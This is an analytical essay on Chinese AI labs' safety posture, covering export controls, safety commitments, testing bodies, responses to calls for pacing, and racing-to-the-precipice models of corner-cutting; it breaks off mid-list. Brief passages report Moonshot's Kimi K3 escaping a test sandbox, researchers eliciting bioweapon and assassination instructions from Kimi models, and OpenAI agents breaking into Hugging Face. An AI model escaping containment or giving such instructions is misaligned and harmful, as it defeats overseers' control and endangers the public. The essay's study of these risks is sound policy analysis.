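Other visitors came back from the same trip impressed by what the labs had achieved with so little. Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, wrote that Chinese labs "suffocated by export controls" had developed an "efficiency moat", and ran an article whose headline claimed that US sanctions had created America's toughest competition. According to PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, a machine-written summary of that article, China is two to three years behind in compute, but its open models are only six to eight months behind.

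The difference between those two lags is weaker evidence of unusual efficiency than it seems. Methods improve everywhere, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. A lab that reaches that level later needs fewer chips, even if its engineers are no better than anyone else's. It can also learn from published research and train on the outputs of stronger models.

Scarcity has probably made Chinese engineers more careful with chips. The World Economic Forum (2025) credits US export controls with prompting improvisation, and the Lowy Institute, in *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, suggests more cautiously that they "may have accelerated" the search for leaner methods. But the best-known example, DeepSeek's R1, only partly supports this. The World Economic Forum notes that DeepSeek's parent company was among several Chinese firms that had stockpiled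 advanced chips before the restrictions. DeepSeek also trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and could sell there until October 2023. Its engineers had limited hardware, but the controls had not yet taken full effect, and a lab without much money would have had to economise anyway.

The controls would make Chinese labs stronger overall only if they also raised efficiency enough to outweigh the loss of chips. Effective compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by what a lab gets out of each. If, for example, the controls left a lab with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage led it to get twice as much out of each one, it would have half the effective compute it would have had without the controls. American labs can also adopt many of the same methods, because DeepSeek and others publish them, and apply them to far more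 chips. In this example, Exponential View's headline would be right only if the controls more than quadrupled efficiency and American labs failed to copy the improvements.

The case is stronger for chipmaking, where American companies can't simply copy the benefit. Hugging Face observed that Chinese chip production had sped up as the US tightened its controls. Graylin also reports that critics of the controls argue that successful workarounds become permanent, while Washington can still revise its rules. A team that has spent months getting its models to run well on Huawei hardware will keep that knowledge even if Nvidia returns to China.

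Chinese chipmakers still have a long way to go. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) found Chinese hardware catching up on several measures but with major bottlenecks ahead. One is the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei's AI processors need to get data quickly. Most of it still comes from abroad, through purchases or smuggling, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Graylin's contacts expected China to need about five more years to develop its own version of the most advanced lithography machines.

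Chan describes semiconductor self-sufficiency as one of Beijing's aggressive aims, so Beijing might have pursued it even without American rules. The controls may have made the labs more willing to help. Even so, Lambert doubts that selling China more Nvidia chips would stop the effort. He told Shao the labs are so short of compute that they would buy both Nvidia and Chinese chips.

### A political grievance

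Several people told Graylin that export controls and US blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main complaint about Washington. The most common request he heard was for the US to take Chinese companies off its lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings they considered unjustified. Huawei had given up asking because it regarded its listing as permanent. Many people he met also doubted that the US would honour any agreement it made.

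However, Graylin was talking to officials and executives as well as developers, and lobbying over sanctions is part of an executive's job. Xu, Lambert and Wang mostly met younger researchers and don't report anyone calling the controls unfair. At Z.ai, which has been on the Entity List, Lambert found people "cautiously excited" about being listed. They told the visitors they had no idea why it had happened, but took it as a sign that their company mattered. They might have been hiding their concern from foreign guests, though a company with a strong grievance would presumably have used the opportunity to complain.

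Chinese engineers may resent American attitudes for reasons other than chips. Before the SAIL trip, Wang interviewed "H", an AI engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, for *Topology of "China AI"* (2025). H called "Chinese AI" merely a geopolitical label and objected to the American belief that Chinese companies steal all their innovations. He thought this belief also hurt Americans, because it gave them a reason not to study what Chinese teams had really invented. His complaint is about recognition, which a chip licence would not address.

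### A cause of weaker safety testing

Several developers argued to Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute. This argument has some logic, because safety tests use chips that could be training a model or serving customers. When chips are scarce, each hour of testing displaces more valuable work, and the lab is more tempted to skip it.

Safety tests may need few chips, though. A lab that uses 50 of its 10,000 chips for safety tests could raise that to 100 by doubling its total stock and keeping the same proportions, or by moving another 0.5% of its existing chips to testing. Tests of agents that work for hours at a time would take more chips, but in most cases a lab's priorities should matter more than its total stock.

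Labs would also have many other uses for extra chips. Lambert describes researchers who want Nvidia chips for training, and Lin's team already had more customers than it could easily serve. ByteDance judged its teams by benchmark scores when Zhang Chi worked there. A manager at such a company who received a thousand new chips would have an obvious reason to train a better model, but none to test the old one more thoroughly.

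If a lack of chips were the main cause of weak testing, labs with more chips should test more, but the visitors' impressions conflict. Lingua Sinica saw staff postpone safety problems even at labs with plenty of compute. Nathan Labenz thought large companies cared more about safety than start-ups did, though perhaps for political reasons.

Other American developers can also buy Nvidia's best chips, but Labenz says their safeguards are far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

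More chips could even make the problem worse. Moonshot's technicians might take the dangers of superintelligence more seriously if they had the compute to build it, but the company would also build more powerful models, and its testing might not keep up. The developers are probably right that a shortage makes testing more expensive, but supplying more chips without conditions wouldn't necessarily lead to much more testing. Washington could find out by offering Chinese labs compute that they could use only for safety evaluations. If labs turned it down or used little of it, that would suggest that chips were never the main obstacle.

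### Catching up without a race

Wang reports that almost nobody in the Chinese labs considers the labs near-peers of Silicon Valley. She associates the term with Chinese international relations scholars who study great-power competition. She writes that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all".

Lab staff depend on their supposed rivals. All the researchers the group met used Claude through intermediaries. Lambert heard some of them mention their own companies' coding tools, but only in addition to Claude. One researcher told Lingua Sinica that his team relied on Western evaluators to judge new models because it didn't trust Chinese benchmarks. Several companies showed the visitors screenshots of praise from Elon Musk or Jensen Huang, the founder of Nvidia. When DeepSeek released V4, Wang found that people online were more interested in the 245-page report on Claude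 Mythos Preview, an American model they couldn't use.

The researchers may have exaggerated their modesty to be polite. The anonymous source who spoke to *The Beijing News* about the visit had no such reason, and boasted that Chinese labs were ahead of the visiting scholars in practical experience. But the source made an exception for "top American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic", which is more convincing than the researchers' modest remarks to a guest. In 2025 H had also told Wang that OpenAI's level seemed out of reach. But he also thought that people in Chinese AI were often overconfident, and that they had treated DeepSeek's success as a decisive victory. The humility that Wang found in 2026 may therefore depend partly on which American model has just come out.

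Lambert thought the "cut-throat geopolitical conversation" he knew from the United States hadn't reached the researchers. But he told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings, and up to five at Alibaba. A researcher would have been foolish to criticise America in front of them and a group of American guests. Lambert also had informal conversations, some of them off the record, so his impression is good evidence that the researchers felt no hostility towards American colleagues, but weaker evidence of what they think about the American government.

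Wang's claim can be true even though these labs work extremely hard to close the gap. Zhang said that catching up was ByteDance's main goal, and almost every lab Wang visited made coding a priority, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over it. But catching up doesn't require finishing first, as a race does. A team that wants to build what Anthropic built last year succeeds when it builds it, even if Anthropic has since moved on. Lambert calls Chinese labs "fast-followers", which start from proof that something works and try to reproduce it well and cheaply. A researcher at such a lab can watch every American release and still honestly say that he isn't racing the Americans.

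The distinction between racing and following would matter most if American labs stopped for a year, because a lab that was racing would have a chance to take the lead, while one that was only following would soon run out of examples and have to decide what to build. None of the visitors reports asking researchers what they would do in that case.

Chinese researchers may be under pressure to hurry even if they never think about America. Chan describes Chinese companies as running their own races in efficiency, adoption and bringing AI into the physical world. They also compete with each other, and almost every team the group met was afraid of ByteDance and its chatbot Doubao. An American slowdown would not relieve that pressure as long as ByteDance kept going. Lingua Sinica found that commercial competition was already pushing companies to release agents they had trouble controlling.

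## Signed warnings and safety commitments

Lab staff spoke to visitors informally and mostly anonymously, but several senior scientists have signed public warnings about existential risk, and some labs have signed safety commitments. These documents clearly show what the signatories endorsed. However, the signatories may have contributed little to the wording, and in many cases they were asking other people to act.

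| Text | Date | Chinese names attached include | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause | 2023 | Huang Tiejun | Developers of models beyond GPT-4 |
| Statement before the Bletchley summit | 2023 | Andrew Yao | Governments and developers |
| Beijing statement on red lines | March 2024 | Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang | Governments and developers |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | The companies that signed |
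| AI Industry Alliance commitments | December 2024 | DeepSeek | The companies that signed |

### Warnings from senior scientists

In the autumn of 2023, before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several Chinese academics who planned to attend signed a statement with Western scientists. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. They warned that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, mandatory registration and audits of advanced systems, and immediate shutdown procedures. They also wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on AI safety.

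These demands addressed existential risk more directly than President Biden's executive order of the same week, which also covered discrimination and jobs, or the EU's draft AI Act, which focused on rights such as privacy. The Chinese signatories were asking for more to address existential risk than Western governments had proposed.

The 30% rule would have required a lab with a research budget of 4 billion yuan to spend 1.2 billion of it on safety. But the figure means little without a definition of safety, especially in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security. A company that counted everything it files under *anquan*, including software that filters political answers, might get much of the way to 30% without studying loss of control. The academics who signed also had no lab budgets of their own to divert.

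In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. ChinaTalk reports that Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang helped draft a consensus statement there on "red lines" that AI should not cross. Xue is a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Zhang is a founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute.

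Under one of the red lines, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A lab whose managers approve a project to automate AI research could therefore argue that it is complying, at least until the system starts a round of improvement that nobody approved.

Some Chinese scientists also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. This demand is stricter than a red line, but a scientist could sign the call and still work on AGI, meaning systems that match people.

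These signatures seem to have had some influence in China. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though one that ranked below economic growth, by going to the Bletchley summit and signing a 2023 statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Their paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

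### What scientists tell Chinese audiences

Speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences help check whether scientists sign English statements mainly to please foreign colleagues. Karson Elmgren examined many of these speeches in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He considers it very unlikely that the warnings are mainly propaganda for foreigners, since most of his sources come from local platforms and nobody promoted them abroad. But he thinks it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety to present themselves as members of a global class of visionaries, particularly those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance.

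Elmgren deliberately chose three of the most outspoken scientists: Huang Tiejun of BAAI and Peking University, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. His review therefore shows how far a senior scientist can go in public, but not how common such views are.

As early as 2015, Huang was writing about machines that could surpass the human brain. He hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether humanity would meet angels or devils. In 2021, he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AGI, which they traced to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people might be unable to control. Elmgren finds the paper muddled. For example, Huang and his colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values,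 but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that only a simulation of the whole brain would work.

Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. In a 2025 interview, he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Elmgren considers this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang also said in the interview that the right response to the risks was to build better defences rather than slow AI down, which he compared to making stronger shields instead of blunting a spear. He may see no conflict between this view and the letter, as a short pause could give the people building defences time to catch up. But his own institute has not produced much safety research.

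Zhou has done more to act on his warnings. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which according to Elmgren has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance together, so a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees.

The 45-degree rule is clear enough as a slogan against neglecting safety, but it is impossible to check because safety and capability have no common unit. If a lab plots its progress at exactly 45 degrees and then measures safety in units half the size, the slope doubles and the angle becomes about 63 degrees, although the model is no safer. Zhou's group has also proposed a ladder of safety techniques. It starts with methods that make a model roughly follow human values, moves up to methods that let people intervene in it, and ends with methods that let it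 reflect on its own actions. Elmgren points out that several rungs are research goals rather than techniques that anyone can use yet.

Zhang Bo, the senior scientist who gave the closing address at AGI-Next, has warned for years about AI that people can't control. In a 2022 speech, before ChatGPT, he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave in ways their makers can't predict or explain. This was not yet full loss of control, because people could still switch the networks off. He has also warned about full loss of control, saying that if machines surpass people, "we will lose control over them", and that such machines should be restricted.

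Zhang also has a commercial reason to stress these problems, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. He argues that machines can't become intelligent if they obey people completely, and that people will have to give them some freedom and initiative. Lin Junyang similarly said at AGI-Next that agents would have to act on their own.

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, shows that interest in the dangers of AI doesn't necessarily lead to support for a slowdown. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists a paper he co-authored in 2021, apparently the one by Huang and colleagues, as an early sign of concern among China's scientific elite. On 2 December 2026, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relays a South China Morning Post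 report that Gao said China should not hold AI back because of "one concern or another".

Gao may not have changed his mind. The 2021 paper was about technical countermeasures, and in Hong Kong he still wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy. He also sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy and was speaking after the government had rejected American calls to slow down, so he had little freedom to say anything else. At the least, his remarks suggest that a researcher who has published on AI risk does not necessarily support a pause.

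Other senior scientists have continued to join debates about extinction. In April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, whose survey of Chinese views on strong AI found widespread belief in an existential risk, joined a panel on the subject hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders' concerns. The article also says that AI Era, a Chinese technology outlet, published a faithful and even sympathetic summary of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, despite his support for chip controls and hostility to the Communist Party. Engineers who read the Chinese technology press could therefore have come across these arguments.

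People can easily misattribute scientists' warnings when they repeat them. In June 2026, WIRED reported on fears that rivalry between China and the US could lead to disaster. Angus writes in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese researchers are increasingly worried about a "Chernobyl" moment. But Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) attributes the remark that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment to a scientist at MIT, in the United States. Angus does quote one unnamed Chinese researcher, who compared the situation to driving ever faster "while the road gets narrower and the fog gets thicker". This is only one person's worry, and it is unclear from the quote whether the researcher works at a lab or a university.

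### What companies have promised

Unlike a scientist who signs a warning, a company that signs a safety commitment promises to do something itself. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

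In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, a body close to the government, published a set of safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, to test their models by attacking them, and to be more open about what the models can and can't do. These promises are mostly about procedure, so a company could keep them and still release a model that its own safety team had found dangerous.

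Z.ai has since announced far more ambitious plans for both AI and safety. In July 2026, Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on the "Touch High Project", which includes building AI systems that can improve themselves. According to *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, he also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes its decisions.

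This is one of the strongest signs that a Chinese lab leader takes the danger seriously, particularly because Tang was speaking to his own staff and not to foreign visitors. But the sum is hard to believe, as the company had raised only around $2 billion in total. If Z.ai spent $2 billion over two years on understanding its models, and that was the 30% Yao and others asked for, its total research budget would be about $6.7 billion. The company was planning a further mainland listing, but Semafor reports that it meant to use the proceeds to pursue AGI. Tang may have meant money that Z.ai hopes to raise later, or he may have counted a lot of ordinary research as safety.

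At Seoul, Zhipu promised to decide in advance what would make it stop. Spending on safety does not fulfil that promise, and Mint's account of Tang's plan mentions no level of danger at which Z.ai would give up on a self-improving system. Such a limit is no longer a remote concern, since Z.ai claimed in August that it had matched Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws automatically. In November, *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reported that the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

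DeepSeek's record is thinner, but Liang Wenfeng co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper that, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, bluntly warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". The warning may not be about catastrophe, since any engineer who builds a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent from doing harm outside it, has to assume that the agent may misbehave. Liang may also have put his name to a paper that others wrote, as chief executives sometimes do. Still, the paper is the clearest public evidence that he recognises a control problem in systems like his own.

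Outsiders have done some of the testing that the Alliance's signatories promised to do. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia's work includes testing whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous requests about biology. Such tests are valuable, but outside groups can usually run them on an open-weight model only after the developer has published it.

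Moonshot's technicians called safety research overrated in the spring. In August, the company's Kimi K3 model got around the limits of a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV's *Explained*. Thorbecke credits a similar finding to Frontier Security, an American company. In both accounts, the model did something its testers had tried to prevent, but either K3 did this in two separate tests or one of the reports has the wrong tester.

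Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice* reports that at the end of September, security researchers got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Moonshot opened an internal review of its safety measures. Opening the review suggests that the company considers such failures unacceptable, but also that its tests before release either missed them or didn't stop the release. Moonshot can fix the next model and block such requests on its own service, but it can't block them in copies that others run.

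Open weights do have uses for safety. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. Chinese developers argue that defenders can inspect and adapt an open model. This is a good argument for cybersecurity, where the same skill can be used to find a vulnerability and fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, since instructions for making one do little to help anyone defend against it.

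### Who can test the models

China's official-sounding counterpart to the British and US safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its leaders launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad, made up of existing institutions including Tsinghua University, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

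As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not test models and imposed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Its leaders said the government supported it, and Singer and colleagues found this credible, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. Its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little history in AI and spent much of its time helping industry grow. Singer and colleagues suggest the center may be there to provide administrative support, or to balance the members who care about safety.

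They believe that several of CnAISDA's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs the association mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. The two motives can easily coexist as long as the association only talks, but they would conflict if Yao or Xue asked it to delay a model from a company the government wanted to promote.

Some of its members do test models themselves, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Some tests check for answers that could harm China's image, and others check whether a model would give advice on making dangerous chemicals.

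Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in addressing severe risks. With Concordia AI, it wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which The Cognitive Revolution calls China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. A later technical report used the framework to evaluate more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Elmgren thinks the laboratory has done much of the best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities.

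Neither organisation can keep a model off the market, a power the Cyberspace Administration has through its permits. Shanghai AI Laboratory can publish an alarming result and hope that the regulator or the developer acts on it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on developers' legal duties, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed independent monitors inside the companies, which Anthropic has proposed for itself and its competitors. Permits give the Chinese state more power over releases than American regulators have, but they reduce catastrophic risk only if the officials who grant them check for it.

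### Replies to calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed.

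The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* names seven companies whose staff signed. None is Chinese, though one, Mistral, is French, and the list is incomplete. No Chinese lab seems to have replied to the letter publicly, but a reply in a Chinese chat group or on a personal account could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. The lack of Chinese names is also weak evidence of what Chinese researchers believe. Even an engineer who fully agreed with the letter would have risked a lot by publicly petitioning the American government alongside competitors' employees, and that government had no reason to listen to him.

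Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September and got a reply within a day. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down, but argued that they could do so only by as much as they led China and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes these passages and objects that nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough. From Beijing, the proposal looked like a plan to keep China behind. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* compared the proposed coordination between American companies to a club that had written its membership rules before drawing up a guest list. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering".

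State media and a ministry don't speak for researchers, but *Global Times* also published the views of Chinese experts, who put the case more mildly. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that they accepted AI carries shared risks, argued that whoever wins a race will face them too, and blamed American anxiety about China for the confrontation. They objected to Amodei's terms rather than his fears, since someone who thought extinction quite likely could still refuse a plan in which one side slows down only after making sure the other can't catch up.

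People in the industry were less concerned with fairness. Mint reports that existential danger seemed distant to some engineers at China's top labs because their models still trailed the American ones. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) reports that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy. That charge is about the Americans' motives, so it doesn't show whether the developers think the danger is real.

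Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were discussing. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells the chips that a faster pace would require, so he had a commercial interest in the matter.

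Xu's view has some merit, since people tend to take a danger more seriously once they have seen it. Zilan Qian made a similar point when she told the Wall Street Journal that staff at American labs may see more dangerous things. But going faster is a poor way to learn about a risk that others have already described in detail, and it would bring the danger closer. Chinese labs also did not need to wait for evidence, since Kimi K3 had got around its sandbox and the UK or American testers who caught it had presumably told Moonshot how.

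Official warnings later became more severe. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI might develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, jacquesthibs reports, but the article did not call for a slowdown. Gao Wen was therefore not contradicting the Party when he told the Hong Kong forum two weeks later that development came first. In China, describing AI as a threat to human survival is apparently seen as compatible with rejecting a pause.

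### Signatories who build models

Yao, Xue, Zhang Hongjiang and Huang all belonged to universities or research institutes when they signed the warnings, and none was building models at a company. Huang came closest as chairman of BAAI, which was one of the first organisations in China to develop large language models, but BAAI is a non-profit and doesn't compete with ByteDance for customers. The full lists of signatories may well include some people from industry.

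Zhipu and DeepSeek signed as companies, which binds their managers, at least morally, but an engineer there may never have read the text, let alone agreed with it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so as individuals, and some added their reasons. No similar statement by the staff of Chinese labs seems to exist. The closest thing to a signed warning from people who build models at a Chinese company may be the DeepSeek paper on untrustworthy agents, which lists Liang as an author.

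## The incentives of latecomers and first movers

Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers might need to go faster before they could feel the risks of advanced AI. He assumed that how far ahead or behind a lab is affects what it knows about danger. Economists have long studied what companies and countries gain by arriving early or late, but mostly focused on profit and growth rather than disasters.

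*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists three main benefits of entering a market first. A pioneer can build a technological lead, secure scarce resources before its rivals, and win customers who would find it costly to switch. Latecomers, however, can benefit from the pioneer's investments, avoid its mistakes, enter when a new technology opens another route, and exploit its slowness to adapt. Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *First Mover Advantage*, adds that a technological lead is hard to keep where technology moves fast, and that securing resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Advanced chips may be an exception, because the US government keeps them from Chinese labs.

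Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that countries that industrialise late develop differently from the advanced countries before them, because they can borrow technology that others have developed and they find substitutes for what they lack. Fishlow (2003), reviewing the book, gives the examples of Germany, where large banks supplied the capital for industry, and Russia, where the state had to do more. A Chinese lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs because it has too few chips is also finding a substitute. But Fishlow points out that failed attempts to catch up were not central to Gerschenkron's theory, so the theory is a poor guide to a latecomer's chances of success.

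### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, brought safety into the picture with a simple mathematical model:

1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.
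4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* is the teams' "enmity". At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

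*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

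More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

The effect of information is more surprising. Teams are always safest when they know nothing. When they know everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety is

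*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

In the model, the race happens once and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The model therefore can't show how dangerous a Chinese lab's AI would be if it arrived seven months after an American one, though it can show how a close follower affects the leader.

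The finding that secrecy makes teams safer also depends on each team making a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can keep responding to each other and may both hold back to avoid a shared disaster. If a firm can hide what it has built, it can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts, so holding back is harder to sustain and secrecy makes the firms less safe. Its assumptions are probably closer to the situation of Chinese and American labs, which constantly watch each other's releases, unless one of them expects to win everything with its next model.

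### What a follower gains by skipping tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If a hypothetical follower seven months behind saved two months by skipping safety tests, it would still be five months behind.

If only the leader earns money, the follower has gained nothing. It gains more if customers will pay for a model that is close to the best. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models something similar, with teams that earn money from products along the way and share it in proportion to their speed. Suppose a lab level with the leader would earn $100 million from a model, each month of delay reduces that by $10 million, and a model ten or more months behind earns nothing.

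| Invented case | With tests | Without tests | Gain from skipping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only first place pays, 7-month gap | 7 months behind, $0 | 5 months behind, $0 | Nothing |
| Closeness pays, 7-month gap | 7 months behind, $30 million | 5 months behind, $50 million | $20 million |
| Closeness pays, 12-month gap | 12 months behind, $0 | 10 months behind, $0 | Nothing |
| Another Chinese lab is 3 weeks ahead | 3 weeks behind that lab | Almost 6 weeks ahead of it | Overtakes its rival |

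The market seems closer to the second row than the first. Alvin Graylin, quoted in ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*, estimates that for 98% of customers, a 1 or 2% difference in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. A lab in the second row has a financial reason to run its tests only if they reduce its own expected losses by more than $20 million. It won't count harm to other people unless it cares about them or has to compensate them.

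Chip controls could widen the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it could reach nine months as the US restricts chip rental and American labs make their models harder to copy. In the example, skipping tests still earns $20 million at nine months, and it is no longer profitable at twelve only because the example assumes that nobody pays for a model ten months old. If old models still sold at a discount, a follower would have a reason to skip tests however far behind it was. A lab with fewer chips might also cut testing to save compute, as Chinese developers have argued.

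With the wider gap, the leader can spend almost twelve months on safety before the Chinese lab catches up, rather than almost seven. In practice, no American lab can easily use that time alone, because its nearest rivals are other American labs. When Tom's Hardware compared Anthropic's best model with the best Chinese one, practically every other Western frontier lab fell between them. If OpenAI spent seven months on safety tests, it would stay ahead of Moonshot but presumably fall behind Anthropic.

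Chinese labs are in much the same position relative to one another. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists a new GLM model from Z.ai in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and another GLM model in August. With rivals this close, spending two months on testing can change which lab is ahead. If all the labs skip their tests, their order stays the same but their models are untested. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Competition with other Chinese labs may therefore be a Chinese lab's strongest reason to cut testing.

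The example covers a single release, and the savings probably don't add up over several. A lab can start work on its next model while it tests the last one, and a follower that depends on copying has to wait for the leader to release something. If neither were true, a follower that skipped tests four times would save eight months, enough to overtake the leader.

### Whether a latecomer is safer

The idea that a latecomer is safer because someone else meets the dangers first depends on three premises:

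1. Models of similar ability bring similar dangers.
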